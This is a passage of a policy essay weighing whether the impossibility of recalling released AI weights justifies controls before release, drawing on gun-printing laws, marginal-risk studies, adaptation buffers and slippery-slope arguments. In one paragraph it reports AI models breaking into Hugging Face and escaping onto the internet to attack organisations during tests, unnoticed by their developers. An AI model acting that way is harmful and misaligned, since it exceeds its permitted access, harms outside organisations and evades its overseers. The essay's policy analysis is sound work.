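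Two other changes explain the new laws better. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports an industry estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide grew from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. A good one now costs a few hundred dollars. Police also reported many more homemade guns from crimes to federal authorities, from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The federal report behind those figures doesn't separate printed guns from guns assembled from kits, so it can't show how much of the rise came from printers, but the rise gave legislators a reason to act.

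Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) quotes one of the sponsors, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who said that a printed gun "doesn't have a serial number or a paper trail" and that the law stops such weapons "at the source". She didn't mention the 2013 files or the attempt to remove them.

The failed removal still played some part in the move to regulate printers. If governments could erase gun designs from the internet, hardly anyone would want to require printers to detect them. But erasing the Liberator alone would have changed little, because it was a crude weapon, other designers soon published better ones, and printers would have become cheap anyway. The failure in 2013 left the printer as one of the few remaining places to intervene, and legislators tried to do so only after a rise in crime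 prompted them.

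## Does failed recall justify control before release?

People who want controls on developers, chips or cloud companies often start from the failure of recall. Once copies of a model are out, they argue, it is too late to prevent the harm, so governments have to act earlier. That skips several steps. The full argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can get every copy of a released or leaked model out of use.
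2. For some models, even a few surviving copies would do grave harm.
3. Only upstream control (on developers before release, or on the machines and services people need to run a model) can prevent that harm.
4. Upstream control costs less than the harm it prevents.

Few people dispute the claim about copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. Three of them work for Z.ai, which publishes open weights, so the point doesn't come only from critics of open weights. The other three premises are much more contested.

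### Harm from many users and harm from one

Some harm grows with the number of people who have a model. Each extra fraudster cheats a few more victims, and each extra person with an image generator can make sexual pictures of people without their consent. Other harm needs only one capable person or group, who might use a model to build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid.

Suppose that 1,000 people want a model for bad purposes and that removal stops 90% of them. If they would all have cheated about the same number of victims, fraud falls by about 90%. But 100 people still have the model, and any of them can attempt an attack. How much safer everyone else is depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed:

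| Chance that one person's attack succeeds | Chance of at least one success among 1,000 people | Among 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

Removal also cuts the risk of a successful attack by about 90% if an attempt is very unlikely to succeed, but it barely reduces that risk if the model makes success likely. Takedowns are therefore least useful against the most dangerous models.

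The table assumes that the 100 people who still find a copy are typical of the 1,000, which is probably too optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip a model's safeguards, and that the worry is highly motivated people. Those people are the most likely to find a copy. If only five of the 1,000 could build a weapon and all five are among the 100, removal hasn't reduced that risk.

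Tse and colleagues describe four levels of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with a developer's resources. The more skilled users can also supply the others, as people who upload altered models already do.

None of this applied strongly to LLaMA or miqu. Mistral could tolerate the miqu leak because the main risk was to its own sales. The second premise is about more dangerous models, and somebody has to show which models those are.

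### What a model adds to existing dangers

A model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if a library book has the same explanation. Kapoor and colleagues define "marginal risk" as the extra danger from open models compared with closed models or with older tools such as web search. In their six-step test for it, an analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily people could defend against that, and states any assumptions and uncertainties.

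They applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six hadn't shown that open models increased the danger, though their conclusions could still be right.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model this way. They rated it as considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because a fine-tuned model lets someone with no skill make such images of a particular person, it can run on a phone or a laptop, and there were already victims.

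The case for upstream control doesn't follow directly from the two ratings. The risk was high for the images, but Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally infeasible to stop the underlying image models from spreading. They supported a crackdown on models tailored to make such images, and on the images themselves. A high marginal risk is a reason to act, but it may still be best to act downstream.

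The low risk rating for software flaws is now out of date. It relied on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's October 2026 test cast doubt on that assumption, although researchers ran the test, so it isn't evidence of crime.

Zhang reports on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. OpenAI could therefore reasonably say that its release added little to what was already available.

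But the next developer can make the same argument. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, each increase looks harmless, but the total rises by 63%. Tse and colleagues warn about this and want developers to review the accumulated change periodically. They also suggest lighter checks for models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. That is sensible for ordinary models, but a model far behind the best can still help with an attack, and the closed model that outperforms it has a company monitoring its users.

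Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open weights add over closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that publishing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, while withholding the weights of others might concentrate a great deal of power. The premise about grave harm may well be true of a few models, but anyone who wants to restrict a particular model should have to show that it is true of that model.

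### Restriction and concentrated power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is the best-known statement of the drawbacks. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. He concludes that the only way to prevent misuse is to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a narrow service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But the people inside the company still have the whole model, and they will become very powerful if AI does.

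Everyone else who wants power then has a reason to get the weights. Some will steal them through bribery or blackmail. Others will train their own model, which Howard thought cost about $100 million, or take jobs at the companies and agencies that control access. Howard expects the most powerful technology to end up with people who can afford to build it or are willing to steal it.

As a partial answer, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes withholding only the most capable weights. Models for learning would stay open to anyone. Models for research and business would be open or gated, with more checks on users for stronger models. Top-tier weights would not be public, but approved organisations could use those models under supervision. An independent body would score each model on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and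 its purpose and safety record. A model's highest score would decide its tier, so a moderately capable model that can act alone for long periods would go into the top one.

Toh and Jain admit that this still concentrates capability in fewer hands. It addresses Howard's worry about students and small companies, who would keep most of what they use now, but not the worry that the people at the top would have stronger models than the public. That gap matters much more if it lasts ten years than three months, so Howard's argument is weaker against a short delay than against a permanent licensing system.

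Howard would regulate what people do with models, not how they are developed, because a model can't hurt anybody until someone uses it. Events in 2026 weakened this claim. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reported that its own models had got onto the internet and attacked three organisations. Neither company noticed at the time. Howard could reply that running a test is a use, but a rule that applies only once a product goes on sale would have missed both cases. They are a good reason to regulate how developers test their models, but they have little bearing on whether to publish weights, since nobody outside the companies had the files.

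Another, simpler objection to regulating only use is that it relies on punishment after the event. Punishment works tolerably well for fraud, where the police can catch some offenders and deter others. It is much less adequate for an attack that kills thousands of people, particularly if the attacker doesn't expect to survive.

### Whether testing would stop anyone

Just Security proposes that every capable model, open or closed, domestic or foreign, should have to pass safety tests before being offered on the American market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control, and a model could be taken off the market if later tests found a flaw. Applying the same tests to American models partly answers the charge that restrictions on Chinese ones are protectionist. China could hardly call the principle unfair, since it already screens models, mainly for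 political content, before companies offer them to the public there.

Testing Chinese models is feasible, and America's standards agency, NIST, has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3. But Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, so outsiders had 11 days to test it before anyone could download the weights. An American testing rule could keep a Chinese model out of American products if it failed, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights in Beijing. For foreign models, a rule meant to impose control before release would therefore take effect only after release.

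Critics say that a ban on failed models would stop only honest companies, because criminals would download the files anyway. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun laws, and that governments ban copyright infringement and child abuse images without expecting everyone to obey. In MacCarthy's view, once platforms and cloud companies had to refuse outlawed models, the models would move to the dark web, where ordinary users would find them as unattractive as everything else there.

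The reply is right about casual users and largely right about models as big as K3, but wrong about a small model that somebody can get from a torrent and run on a laptop. Driving a model underground reduces fraud by people who won't bother to look for it, but the argument for upstream control rests on the harder problem of the few who will. MacCarthy accepts that servers and users abroad are the real difficulty and would deal with them through cooperation with China, which has its own reasons to fear biological weapons and cyberattacks. That may be the best hope for a ban, though it depends on two governments that were still arguing over chips and stolen technology in late 2026.

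The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against restriction in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They borrow the term "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy to describe any attempt to limit how many people can get powerful AI, and they argue that such limits can't last. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need "increasingly draconian measures" to keep the same ability from spreading.

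They add that nonproliferation leaves society brittle. If the only defence is keeping the weights secret, one leak defeats it. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw affects all of them, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies have the weights, only their staff can do safety research that requires access to the weights.

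Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish whatever the rules are. They claim only that their scheme would make the spread of the strongest models rarer and more expensive. That is a fair reply to the point about leaks, because controls can be worth having even if they sometimes fail. The brittleness objection applies to a government that relies on these controls and neglects everything else. Whether governments would do that is a political question, and Narayanan and Kapoor have some reason to worry, because giving one order to a company is much easier than improving security in every hospital.

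### Adaptation and the time it needs

The third premise is that only upstream control can prevent the harm. The main alternative is adaptation, which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. They recommend it as a complement to restriction, which becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced models and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

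In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that a government can monitor the most advanced models at any moment by tracking the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But keeping a particular ability out of reach, such as helping a novice make smallpox, gets harder each year because the ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needs less and less uranium. At first the authorities can watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

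Toner's alternative is to use what the essay calls the "adaptation buffer", the period between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first widely available one. During that period, defenders know what is coming, so they can warn the companies that run power grids and water systems, build the new ability into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

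At cyberattacks, open models now trail closed ones by a few months, down from the six to ten months that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured in 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

Whether that is enough time depends on the defence. The Firefox attacks worked because users had not yet received the fixes, and a software company can shorten that delay within months. Schools, hospitals and small public agencies are worse off because many run old systems and have nobody to update them. Work on defences against biological attacks can start before any model is dangerous, because an attacker needs materials and equipment wherever the instructions came from. For example, a company can check orders for synthetic DNA without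 knowing which model the customer used.

A short restriction can give defenders time to adapt. If open models will match a closed one in six months and the defence takes nine months to build, a three-month delay in publishing would close the gap. If the defence takes three years, the delay would need to be two and a half years, and no American rule could achieve that while developers in other countries continue to publish. Control before release is therefore most useful when adaptation is nearly fast enough without it.

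The opponents of nonproliferation accept some of this. Toner favours limited delays to lengthen the buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that testing before release could give defenders more time if done well. Z.ai has tried something similar voluntarily. Tse and colleagues report that it let approved security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened access more widely and through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The later Firefox test used the same model, so the head start didn't give everyone time to prepare.

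Adaptation can fail too. Toner expects serious trouble if several new threats arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The second case would leave no buffer in which to adapt, and controls on future releases wouldn't help either. Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic about computer security, where they think better tools for finding flaws have tended to favour defenders, but they also describe a painful period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

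Adaptation also needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little of the work they recommend. Unless that changes, calling adaptation the better option won't protect anybody. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold for releasing a model partly by how well society could absorb the harm. This is reasonable in principle, but published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

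### How evasion can make a rule harsher

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, shows how a mild law that many people evade can lead to a strict law that voters would have rejected at the start, a risk that the mild law's supporters may overlook. In his example, voters can keep marijuana legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with intrusive searches and heavy penalties. Any change in the law needs 55% of the vote.

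| Voters' ranking, best first | Share of voters | Legal to mild ban | Mild to strict ban | Legal straight to strict ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, mild, strict | 10% | No | No | No |
| Legal, strict, mild | 20% | No | Yes | No |
| Mild, legal, strict | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| Mild, strict, legal | 10% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strict, legal, mild | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict, mild, legal | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
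| Total in favour | | 60% | 60% | 50% |

A strict marijuana ban fails if proposed first but passes after a mild one has passed. The result depends on the 20% who would rather keep marijuana legal but think a law people openly flout is worse than a harsh one. They don't change their minds. Former president William Howard Taft behaved much like them. He opposed Prohibition because he thought it would be nearly impossible to enforce, but once it was law he upheld warrantless wiretaps to enforce it.

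Volokh suggests several reasons why this pattern, the enforcement-need slope, may be common. People resent those who break a law and get away with it, and politicians would rather call for tougher enforcement than admit their law was a mistake. A ban also drives out the more law-abiding users, so the ones who remain attract less sympathy.

Evasion sometimes leads to repeal instead, as it eventually did with Prohibition, when flagrant violations persuaded many people to give up on the law. In Volokh's example, only 50% of voters prefer legal marijuana to a strict ban, so repeal would require another 5% to change their minds. That could happen if strict enforcement fails visibly or starts to hurt people who obey the law.

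American controls on encryption followed the second path. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a government backdoor into private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

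Both paths are plausible for AI models. If a law forbade American platforms to host any model that had failed a safety test, some users would get the model from a foreign site, and companies that obeyed would complain about rivals that didn't. People who had opposed the law might then support blocking the site, or making cloud companies check what their customers run, because they disliked seeing law-abiding companies lose out. But if thousands of businesses relied on the banned models, they would push for repeal, and the benefits they described in the open letter of July 2026 would give them a strong case. Escalation seems more likely after a deadly attack with a model that few companies need.

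The slippery slope is a prediction about votes and doesn't prove that the stricter rule is wrong. Volokh had once defended cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers might wear hats and sunglasses to avoid being identified, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner no matter who was driving. Volokh accepted that this might happen but didn't think it would be so bad.

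### Limits on upstream powers

Kapoor and Narayanan ask those who want strong government action to say where they would stop, and whether they would restrict open weights, require approval for every new model, or control where researchers can travel. This is a fair request, and there are several ways to answer it, though none is foolproof.

The most obvious way to limit control before release is to set a narrow threshold, but the threshold has to be defined well. Toh and Jain define their top tier as models at or near the frontier. If that means the best models of the day, a model drops out of the tier when better ones appear, though it is still just as dangerous. If it means a fixed level of ability, the tier takes in more models every year until it covers ones that run on a laptop. A threshold for a specific danger, such as substantially helping a novice to make a known pathogen, is easier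 to justify than one for general ability, but it still needs a rule for what happens once the ability is freely available. The abandoned export rule of January 2025 included such a rule, exempting closed models that used less computing power than the largest published model.

Courts can check an agency that acts on weak evidence, as they would have under Anthropic's bill. For open weights, this works only if the developer has to wait for the ruling before releasing them. The law could impose a short automatic hold on release that ends unless the government persuades a court to extend it. The government would have to show its evidence early, and if it was wrong, the developer would lose a few weeks.

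The June 2026 order against Anthropic is a good example of what such a rule should prevent. Kapoor and Narayanan think an intervention needs a stronger case if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal government process. The order did all three, in a letter that no other agency had reviewed.

When lawmakers take a first step, they can also forbid the next one in the same law. Volokh suggests that a law allowing red-light cameras could forbid fining owners who weren't driving. A later legislature could repeal that ban, but it would have to do so openly. A constitutional right is harder to remove, and it can make moderate rules easier to pass. Gun owners who were sure that the courts would block confiscation would have less reason to oppose registration. Similarly, a firm legal right to publish models below the threshold might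 make open-weight developers less hostile to testing models above it.

Volokh describes a related slope in which an early measure makes a later one cheaper. For example, voters who reject street cameras with face recognition as too expensive may accept the software once the cameras are up. Similarly, a government that puts location checks into every exported chip has already paid for much of what it would need to switch chips off remotely. Requiring hardware that reports its location but can't accept a shutdown command would keep that later step expensive, and is a stronger safeguard than a promise never to send such a command.

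Expiry dates fit the argument from adaptation best, because a restriction meant to give defenders time should end when they have had it. To extend the restriction, the government would have to show that the danger remained and that it had used the delay to improve the defences. But legislators often renew expiring laws, as Congress did in 2013 with its ban on guns that metal detectors can't find. An expiry date works better if renewal requires new evidence about the particular model, since by then open models elsewhere may have the same ability and the restriction may no longer protect anyone.
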